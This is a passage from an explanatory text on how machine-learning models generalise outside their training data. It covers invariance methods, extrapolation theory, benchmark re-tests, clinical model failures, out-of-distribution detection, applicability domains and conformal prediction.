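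The guarantee holds only if whatever was stable across the training environments stays stable in the new one. If the background had predicted the correct label 80% of the time in both cities, the method would have had no basis for rejecting it. Testing the model on a held-out environment gives evidence about only that environment.

The method has done less well in practice than the argument suggests. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) report that no method designed for new environments had convincingly beaten plain empirical risk minimisation on standard benchmarks, even though the latter simply pools all the training data. They cite, among others, a comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to propose invariant risk minimisation. Gupta and colleagues think such methods discard too much, since whatever varies between environments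 may still be useful once the environment is known. This suggests that real shifts seldom divide features neatly into stable and misleading ones, though it does not refute the reasoning about the two cities.

### Inferring the context from unlabelled cases

Gupta and colleagues therefore have the model infer its environment from earlier inputs. In training, their method picks an environment at random and draws a sequence of inputs from it. The model predicts each input's label from that input and the earlier ones, but not from the earlier inputs' labels. In use, it does the same with inputs from the new environment as they arrive. Someone reading unfamiliar handwriting similarly uses the clear letters to make out the doubtful ones.

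They compare this with asking whether smoking causes cancer. Smoking does not cause cancer in every person, but the relationship becomes more stable as we add other causes such as diet and genes. The method likewise adds information about the environment to the model's inputs instead of removing features that vary. The vapour-pressure law similarly took air pressure as an input, but here nobody has to tell the model which condition matters.

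One of their tests used handwritten digits and letters, with each writer as an environment. The average accuracies for writers not in the training data were as follows.

| Earlier inputs available | Plain pooling | With earlier inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| 25 | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| 100 | 79.3% | 87.8% |

For the hardest writer, accuracy rose from 59.8% with no earlier inputs to 70.6% with 100. When the training sequences mixed different writers, average accuracy with 100 earlier inputs reached only 80.9%. This is good evidence that the model used information about the writer.

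The evidence is different for tumour detection in a new hospital, where the method scored 92.0% with no earlier inputs and 90.8% with 100, compared with 68.6% for plain pooling. Mixing hospitals in the training sequences made almost no difference. The large improvement over pooling cannot have come from inferring which hospital the images came from, since the method did best when its only image from that hospital was the one it was classifying.

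One theorem covers a simple case in which the inputs with each of two labels form a bell-shaped cluster, and the clusters' positions and shapes differ between environments. In a new environment, the model can use unlabelled inputs to find the two clusters, but not to determine which label belongs to which. In the proof, it assigns the labels as in the most similar training environment. Its predictions are then the best possible, provided the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. Unlabelled inputs cannot confirm this scope condition, because swapping the labels leaves the inputs unchanged, but a few labelled cases from the new environment could.

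### Extrapolating smooth functions

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang proved a different kind of guarantee in *Into the Danger Zone* (September 2026), for predictions well outside the range of the training data. They assume that the true function is *holomorphic*, a very strong form of smoothness in which the function equals, near every point, an infinite sum of powers of its variables. Exact values on one interval then determine the function wherever it extends from there with this smoothness, so extrapolation is at least possible in principle.

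How far it works depends on where the function stops being smooth. Take *f*(*x*) = 1/(*x* + 3), which shoots off to infinity at −3, and suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. A suitable polynomial of degree *n* has an error between −ω and ω that shrinks roughly like

$$\left(\frac{\zeta(\omega)}{\zeta(3)}\right)^{n},\qquad \zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}.$$

At ω = 2 the fraction is 3.73/5.83, or 0.64, so each extra degree removes about a third of the error. At ω = 3 the fraction is 1 and the error no longer shrinks. Noise in the data is a further problem. At ω = 2 it can grow roughly like 3.73<sup>*n*</sup>, a factor of about 500,000 for degree 10. Controlling the noise requires a lower degree, and the error then falls much more slowly as data accumulate.

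Suppose the cook measures the boiling point at the coast on many days, over which the weather varies the air pressure by about 4 kilopascals. Near one atmosphere, the boiling point falls by about 0.28°C for each kilopascal drop in pressure. A straight line with this slope gives about 91°C at 70 kilopascals, much closer to the true 90°C than the old figure of 100°C. But an error of 0.1°C in the measured change across the 4-kilopascal range would shift that prediction by about 0.8°C.

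Adcock and colleagues find that noise is less of a problem for functions of many variables if the function is smoother in the later variables than in the earlier ones. Under a condition that links this smoothness to the size of the new region, the error with *m* examples falls roughly like *m*<sup>1−1/*p*</sup>, where *p* is between 0 and 1. With *p* = 1/2, ten times as many examples cut the error about tenfold. If the region extends equally far in every variable, this rate is the same as inside the training range. The guarantee covers any distribution of inputs within the region, even one with every case outside the training range. More data from the training distribution therefore help here, because smoothness links the two distributions.

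In experiments, extrapolation worked further out than the theory guarantees. For one family of functions with 32 variables, the theory does not guarantee convergence once the region extends beyond about 1.34 times the training range in each direction, but the error still fell steadily at 1.8 times, though more slowly than inside the range. For a function that models an electrical circuit, ten times as much data cut a neural network's error by a factor of about 2.5 inside the training range and about 1.5 at 1.3 times that range.

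A learner can extrapolate badly even from a smooth function if it is unsuited to that function. The function *x*² is as smooth as a function can be, yet the network built from straight segments gave 51 at *x* = 10 instead of 100. A polynomial of degree two would have been exactly right. The theorem of Adcock and colleagues concerns networks that imitate polynomials and must be designed for a given region. Their experiments used ordinary networks with no information about the region, and nobody has yet explained why these did so well.

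The scope condition is that the true function is smooth enough throughout the new region. Data from the training range cannot establish this, since a function can be smooth there and bend sharply just outside. People can sometimes derive this condition before deployment, unlike most of the others. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of many families of differential equations depend holomorphically on their parameters, so an engineer who knows that such an equation governs a system also knows how smooth the function is. For example, the physics of vapour pressure rules out a sudden jump in the boiling point at 80 kilopascals, which the cook's readings could not do.

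## How trained models perform outside their training data

The guarantees for distribution shift depend on assumptions that people can seldom check before they use a model, so researchers also measure how much accuracy models lose in practice. The shifts they have studied range from mild, such as new photographs from the same website, to severe, such as patients at another hospital or a kind of question absent from the training data.

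### New photographs from the same website

ImageNet is a collection of web photographs sorted by people into 1,000 classes, such as "computer mouse" and "pier". For years, researchers usually measured progress in image recognition by the share of ImageNet's test photographs that a model labelled correctly. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels using the original instructions.

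Every model did worse on the 10,000 new photographs. The one with the highest original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and a much older one fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The scores lay close to the line

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

so a model with an original score of 80% would get about 69% on the new photographs.

Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new photographs because these were slightly harder than the originals. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models nearly regained their original scores. A small difference in how people filtered the photographs had lowered accuracy by as much as the field had raised it in about five years. Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 photographs it accounts for only about one percentage point either way. The drop also seems unlikely to have arisen because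 researchers had tuned their models to the original test's particular photographs over long use. Later models had undergone more of this tuning but lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a telephone, but ImageNet counts only one label as correct. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models using lists of all the correct labels. On these lists, about 48% of the new photographs had more than one correct label, compared with about 16% of the old ones. When any correct label counted, the drop shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

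However, the 16% figure for the old photographs is probably too low. Trained annotators relabelled the old test set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). They found more than one correct label for 33.3% of the photographs, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. If the old photographs have more acceptable answers than Anzaku and colleagues counted, models' scores on them should rise too, which would widen the gap again. The scoring therefore explains some of the drop, but how much is uncertain.

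### Whether better models stay better

The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new photographs. If rankings also held under other shifts, people could choose a model by its score on familiar data, even without knowing how far the score would fall. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models of many types. They measured each model's accuracy on new cases from its training distribution and on cases from another distribution. They then stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100% and fitted a straight line to the pairs of scores. In the table, *R*² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

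| Training data | Test data | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Re-collected ImageNet photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models with earlier training on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without it | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

The pattern became known as "accuracy on the line". It is much more regular than one would expect from the theoretical bounds, but Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was detecting tumours in images of tissue. Models that were right 95% of the time on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital that stained and photographed its slides differently.

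A line can also hold for a whole test set while most of the cases in it follow the opposite pattern. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases, and model B does better than model A on familiar data:

| | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (770 cases) | 600 | 580 |
| Group 2 (230 cases) | 130 | 200 |
| All 1,000 cases | 730 | 780 |

One model can be more accurate than another overall but less accurate on more than three quarters of the cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of cases on which models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse. For chest X-rays from a hospital absent from training, the correlation across models between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases was 0.86. Within a group of 55,000 of the roughly 71,000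 X-rays, it was −0.60. In a set of drawings, only about 6% of the cases formed a group with a clearly negative correlation.

Anyone who searches enough subsets will find some odd ones, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of models to choose the cases and another to measure the correlation. Random subsets of the same size still showed a strong positive correlation. Wrong labels could also produce a negative correlation, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. But the correlation was near zero for the cases that models most often got wrong, which suggests that bad labels are not the main cause. The groups also make medical sense. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or conditions of the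 lining around the lungs.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most such test sets cannot reveal whether a model relies on misleading clues, because the clues remain useful in the new data. If a model recognises cats by their indoor backgrounds, testing it on photographs of indoor cats from another city will not reveal the problem. The results of Miller and colleagues still hold for the shifts they measured, but they give little reason to expect the same pattern where such clues stop working.

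### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Epic, a US medical records software company, supplies a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers often judge such models by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that it did considerably worse.

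Later work confirmed that this was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and reports an AUC of 0.65. Few hospitals match this average, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as the best that Epic had reported. Some of this spread may come from how the model was tested, since many researchers judge it by each patient's highest score, although it produces new scores throughout a hospital stay.

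Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model, so the poor results don't describe the latest one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and only a small share of the alerts were correct. A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, because the share of correct alerts depends on how rare sepsis is and the AUC does not. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

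### Orbits without Newton's law

A model may also face a new question about familiar inputs. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would go, but Newton's laws also gave the forces on them and applied to much more than orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's laws. A foundation model is trained on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks.

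Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect for solar systems outside its training data. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that planets stay where they are.

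To find out what else the model had learned, they used an *inductive bias probe*. Many rules fit any small dataset, so the rule that a learner settles on reveals its inductive bias. The probe has five steps:

1. Choose a theory and the *state* that it assigns to each input. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
2. Make many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. For the orbits, there were 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with a different linear function of the state.
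3. Finetune a separate copy of the model on each dataset. Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how alike their outputs are for each pair of inputs.
5. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a learner that receives the true state.

If the orbit model generalises by Newtonian state, each copy of it should give similar outputs for inputs with similar states, whichever dataset that copy learned from. The model often gave similar outputs for very different states, and different outputs for similar states.

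A more concrete test used the force between a planet and the sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues finetuned the model to predict this force. They then took five samples of its predictions and had a program search for the formula that best fitted each one. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) and another was sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance at all. When the program received the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time, so the search method was not to blame.

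The five formulas are good evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law to the new task. They do not show that the model contains five laws, because a flexible search will return a different approximation for each sample if the model's predictions follow no simple formula.

The task was arguably unfair, since a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and the model saw only positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including the force at two moments from every test system in the finetuning data. The masses are constant within each system, so the model only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it too failed to recover the law.

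The probe tests only for a theory that someone has specified in advance, and a model that scores low on it may still have learned something useful for new tasks. Vafa and colleagues also trained models on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but in the probe it tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. It had apparently learned the parts of the board that mattered for its training task. Training on the transcripts lowered its score for telling different boards apart (from 0.84 to 0.62) but raised its accuracy on a new task, judging which colour had more pieces on the board (from 75.4% to 95.6%).

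In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets and ten values of the force on each. They asked the models to predict the remaining values without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The experiment is weak evidence about current language models, because it used only five orbits and newer models have replaced these three, which date from 2025.

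### A reply about the orbits

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which was random at the start of training. The model therefore had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

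Liu and colleagues gave their own model continuous coordinates instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the positions in training largely fixed this. What the model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal numbers encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, they encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

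Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. For a short time step Δ,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \Delta^2\,\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t),$$

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** is the acceleration that the sun's pull gives it. A model that has only the last two positions cannot fit a whole ellipse, and has to use something like the acceleration.

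This shows that transformers can represent the force, but it does not overturn the result of Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used the same solar mass in every simulation, which makes the force much easier to learn. They also tested whether the force could be read off the model's internal numbers, but a model may encode a quantity without using it in a new task. They expect the Newtonian version to do better far outside its training data, but present this as speculation. Within the training distribution, the Keplerian version, which used more past positions, predicted orbits more accurately, so someone who compared only those scores would have chosen it. The people who restricted the other version to two past positions already knew the form of Newton's law.

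### The same questions in another form

Researchers often test language models by changing the form of a question while keeping the task the same. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives accuracies before and after several such changes.

| Task | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out who receives something in a short story | Another language | 98% | 83% |
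| | Different wording | 98% | 71% |
| Questions about prices | Another currency format | 96% | 91% |
| | Typing errors | 96% | 80% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Different symbols for the options | 65% | 60% |
| | An added distractor | 65% | 55% |

The losses range from 5 to 27 points, although none of the changes alters what the task requires. This suggests the model's success depended partly on the form of the question. But new wording can also make a question harder for anyone, as the new ImageNet photographs were harder. Separating the two explanations requires testing people on both versions. The losses also come from one fairly weak model. By late 2026, leading models scored far above 65% on exam questions of this kind.

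The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of test. *Perplexity*, a common measure of how well a language model predicts, is low when the model gives the right answers a high probability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows a model through its training. On familiar data, perplexity fell as performance rose, with a correlation of −0.94, but on unfamiliar data the version of the model with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

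A model can have lower, and therefore better, perplexity than another and still make more mistakes, because a few confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. Suppose one model answers nine of ten questions correctly, giving each right answer a probability of 99%, but gives the right answer to the tenth a probability of one in a million. Its perplexity is about 4.0. A more cautious model gives the right answer a probability of 60% on the seven questions it gets right and 30% on the three it gets wrong. Its perplexity is about 2.1, although it makes three times as many mistakes.

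### What counts as outside

Vafa and colleagues knew their training distribution exactly because they wrote the program that generated it. Nobody can describe a large language model's training distribution as precisely. Developers train these models on vast collections of web pages, books and computer code, usually in several stages, and often do not publish the collections.

Even with access to all the training data, people would have to decide which similarities count. Typing errors and questions in several languages are common on the web, so a prompt with typing errors may resemble the training data more than a tidy one does. In the table above, "before" refers to the original form of the test questions, and the changed form may be no further from the training data than the original. Few kinds of text are entirely absent from such broad data, so it is more useful to ask how rare a kind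 of text was.

The distance between two sets of data also depends on what they are used for. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a way to judge from a language model's internal numbers whether its computer code is correct. Artificial examples worked fairly well for setting up the method on one programming test, where using them instead of examples from the test's own source lowered accuracy from 50% to 42%. The same examples worked badly on another test, where accuracy fell from 52% to 22%.

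Methods for inferring from a model's behaviour whether a particular test was in its training data are unreliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that they were correct just over 60% of the time. One method compares a model's response to the suspect text with its response to artificial text that it cannot have seen. On samples the size of a typical test, the difference in style between the real and artificial texts hid any sign that the model had seen the real one.

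Uncertainty about what a model was trained on weakens claims that it succeeded or failed outside its training data. A model that correctly answers a supposedly new question may have seen a near copy of it in training. If it fails, the question may simply be difficult or ambiguous, and the model might fail in the same way on familiar material. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Broad data do make it more likely that training included something like the new case, but they may also repeat the same misleading clue, as when most photographs of cows show grass.

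In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. No one had written down a proof that the models could have copied, so these successes show that models trained on existing mathematics can reach results it did not contain. The failure of one orbit model to find Newton's law might have led people to doubt this. However, the definitions, related theorems and many of the techniques were available to learn from, so the proofs do not show how much the models' methods differed from those in the training data.

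Mathematicians or proof-checking software can verify each step of a model's proof, so a correct proof holds however the model found it and however many times it failed first. A hospital cannot check a sepsis warning in this way when the warning arrives. It needs to know how often the model is right about patients like its own, which requires results from those patients.

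## Detecting inputs outside a model's limits

A hospital that cannot check a sepsis warning when it arrives could still avoid some errors if the model gave no answer when it is most likely to be wrong. Researchers have developed several ways to decide whether a model should answer each new input. Some estimate the chance of an error, and others measure how much the input differs from the training data.

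### Declining to answer

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, which researchers call the *reject option*. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs *c*, perhaps for a doctor's time. If the most likely label has probability *p*, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The classifier should therefore answer only when

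$$p > 1 - c.$$

With *c* = 0.2, the classifier should answer when *p* is above 0.8. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the exact probability above this threshold doesn't matter, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

Suppose a model classifies 100 X-rays. It gives its most likely label a probability of 95% for 60 of them, 85% for 20 and 60% for the remaining 20.

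| X-rays the model answers | Share answered | Expected errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 14 | 14% | 14 |
| *p* above 80% | 80% | 6 | 7.5% | 6 + 20 × 0.2 = 10 |
| *p* above 90% | 60% | 3 | 5% | 3 + 40 × 0.2 = 11 |

Chow's rule gives the middle row, which has the lowest cost. A model's *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and lowering coverage reduces the error rate among those answers.

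A hospital that can't put a number on how bad it is to decline a case could set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum share of cases to answer and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's. The model answers the cases with the lowest expected error, up to some threshold, so it needs to rank cases correctly by risk.

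Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If the model in the example wrongly assigned 95% to the 20 hardest X-rays, it would answer all 100 and make 14 errors.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish *ambiguity rejection* from *novelty rejection*. A case is ambiguous if, for example, sick and healthy patients can have the same recorded features. It is novel if it is too unlike the training examples. Training data can show how often ambiguous cases turn out each way, but not how often novel ones do.

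### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The score is usually based on the model's confidence, the input's distance from the training data, or an estimate of how likely the input is under the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these reliably indicates whether an input came from a different distribution.

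A classifier for cats and dogs has to divide its probability between those two labels even when the photograph shows an aeroplane. It may assign a high probability to one label if the aeroplane has features that separate cats from dogs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based tests also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images. Low confidence does not always mean that an image is unfamiliar, because the models often had low confidence on familiar photographs that showed several objects.

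Researchers usually measure an image's distance from the training images by comparing their *features*, the numbers that a network computes from each image. But a network learns only the features that its task requires. When Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the task did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. A distance-based detector separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Using only the most relevant features helped considerably, but the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were often poor for another.

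Estimating the density of training inputs does not reliably identify unfamiliar ones, because an input that is rare in training is not necessarily more common elsewhere. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a density model gives them the same score. Yet 2 is about seven times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar curve. Density also depends on the scale used to measure the inputs, much as simplicity depended on vocabulary in Goodman's riddle.

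One remedy is to add an "anything else" label and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The label then worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another remedy is to train the model to be unsure about a large set of outside images. This helped it detect most new kinds of object, but also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which it should have been able to classify.

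### When detection can be learned

Despite these failures, detectors do reasonably well on many standard tests. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examine the conditions under which detection can work. Their learner has labelled familiar cases but no unfamiliar ones, and has no information about how common unfamiliar cases will be in use. They call detection *learnable* for a set of possible situations if a single algorithm, given enough training data, comes as close as we like to the best available rule in every one of them.

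No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, except in the trivial case where the available rules all flag the same inputs. This is because the two distributions can overlap, so that one kind of input occurs in both. It is best to flag such an input if unfamiliar cases are common in use and to accept it if they are rare. The training data are the same either way, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both situations.

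Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- the class of rules has a finite VC dimension;
- every input is flagged by at least one rule;
- there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept.

For ordinary neural networks that are large enough, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition because they have finitely many pixels and colours, but there are so many possible photographs that meeting it doesn't help much.

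Detection is still learnable in some settings. If the training distribution is one of a finite number and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds, meaning that a single rule is close to the best available both for the familiar cases and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Detection is also learnable, with a suitable class of rules, when a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

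Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain why a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs makes detection learnable. If every unfamiliar input is more than 10 units from every familiar one, any input within 10 units of a training example must be familiar. A detector that accepts only such inputs never accepts an unfamiliar one, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples fill in the familiar region. The paper also shows that without a minimum distance or some other assumption, such as smooth densities, a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from one situation to another.

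The minimum distance is a scope condition on the detector itself. The training data cannot establish it, because they contain no unfamiliar cases.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists who predict toxicity from molecular structure have long used a similar distance rule for their models, which are called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSARs). A model's *applicability domain* is the range of molecules for which it makes predictions with a given reliability. *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models* lists a defined domain among the five principles that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, set for validating these models.

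*Estimation of acute oral toxicity in rat using local lazy learning* gives a typical calculation. Chemists find the distance from each compound in a reference set to its nearest neighbour, and set the threshold

$$D_T = \bar d + Z\sigma,$$

where *d̄* is the average of these distances, σ is their standard deviation and *Z* is a number that the chemists choose, here 0.5. One common distance is 1 minus the share of structural fragments that two molecules have in common. If two molecules contain 12 different fragments between them and share 9, the distance is 0.25. With an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.12, the threshold is 0.36. The model's prediction for a compound 0.45 from its nearest neighbour would then count as unreliable.

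The choice of *Z* strongly affects how many compounds fall within the threshold. If the distances followed a bell curve, setting *Z* to 0.5 would exclude about 31% of the reference compounds themselves. The choice of data also affects the size of the domain. In *Toxicity Classification of Oxide Nanomaterials*, removing low-quality data generally made the domains smaller, so a model with better data could cover fewer materials.

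Chemists disagree about whether a model's applicability domain depends only on its training data. *From QSAR to deep learning* applies the domains of two simpler models to a neural network because all three learned from the same compounds. *Titania* holds that the domain also depends on the computational method. The second view is more plausible, because two models that fit the same points can extrapolate differently, as a polynomial and a network built from straight segments did for *x*². The definition of an applicability domain refers to reliability, but the calculation measures only similarity, so someone has to check separately that the model's errors increase with distance from the training data.

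### Conformal prediction

A method called *conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about errors. Instead of a single label, it produces a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version:

1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
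2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and let *q* be the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every label that would have a score of at most *q*.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, *q* is the 90th lowest score. If *q* is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model assigns a photograph a 50% probability of being a fox squirrel, 35% a grey fox and 15% a bucket, the set is "fox squirrel or grey fox".

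The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right label}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

or between 90% and 91% in the example, if no two scores are equal. It requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This holds for any model, however bad, but a bad model will produce large and uninformative sets. For numerical predictions, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version that produces an interval around the model's prediction.

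In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of prediction sets or intervals that contain the right answer, not the share of cases answered. The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so a method can reach 90% overall by covering 94% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones, if a tenth of the cases are hard. In simulations from *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), the standard method reached its 90% target overall but fell short on hard cases.

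Under covariate shift, the cases are no longer exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the guarantee to this setting by applying the weights used in reweighting, so calibration scores count for more if similar inputs are more common in use. If the new case's own weight is more than a share α of the total, the calibration cases can't support a finite interval, and the method returns an infinite one, which amounts to declining to answer. For example, with 99 calibration cases of weight 1 and α = 10%, a new case of weight 7 has 6.6% of the total and gets a finite interval, while one of weight 20 has 16.8% and gets an infinite interval.

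The weighted guarantee holds if the weights are right and the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. For other changes, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds how much coverage can be lost. The bound depends on how much the distribution of the model's errors would change if the new case swapped places with a calibration case. Estimating that change usually requires labelled cases from the new setting.

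### Tests under realistic shifts

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. On new cases from the training distribution, the conformal methods' intervals covered the true value in at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. The average coverage of the 11 methods that always return a finite interval fell to between 40% and 75% under the hardest shifts, which included concrete older than any specimen in the training data and a kind of engine fault absent from training.

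The remaining method, a form of weighted conformal prediction, gave no answer in 85% of cases on average. Its intervals contained the true value in close to 95% of the cases it answered, but for concrete strength the figure was only 67%. Giving it the exact weights did not change how often it answered, because the calibration data contained too few relevant cases. Improvements from tuning the methods on the original data did not carry over to the hardest shifts.

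The drop can be even larger in medicine. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports on five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Four met a 90% coverage target on patients from the original dataset, but all five fell below 25% on a demonstration sample from another hospital database. With only two possible labels, picking one at random would have covered about half the patients. The second sample was a deliberate stress test, so its result may be worse than a typical hospital would see.

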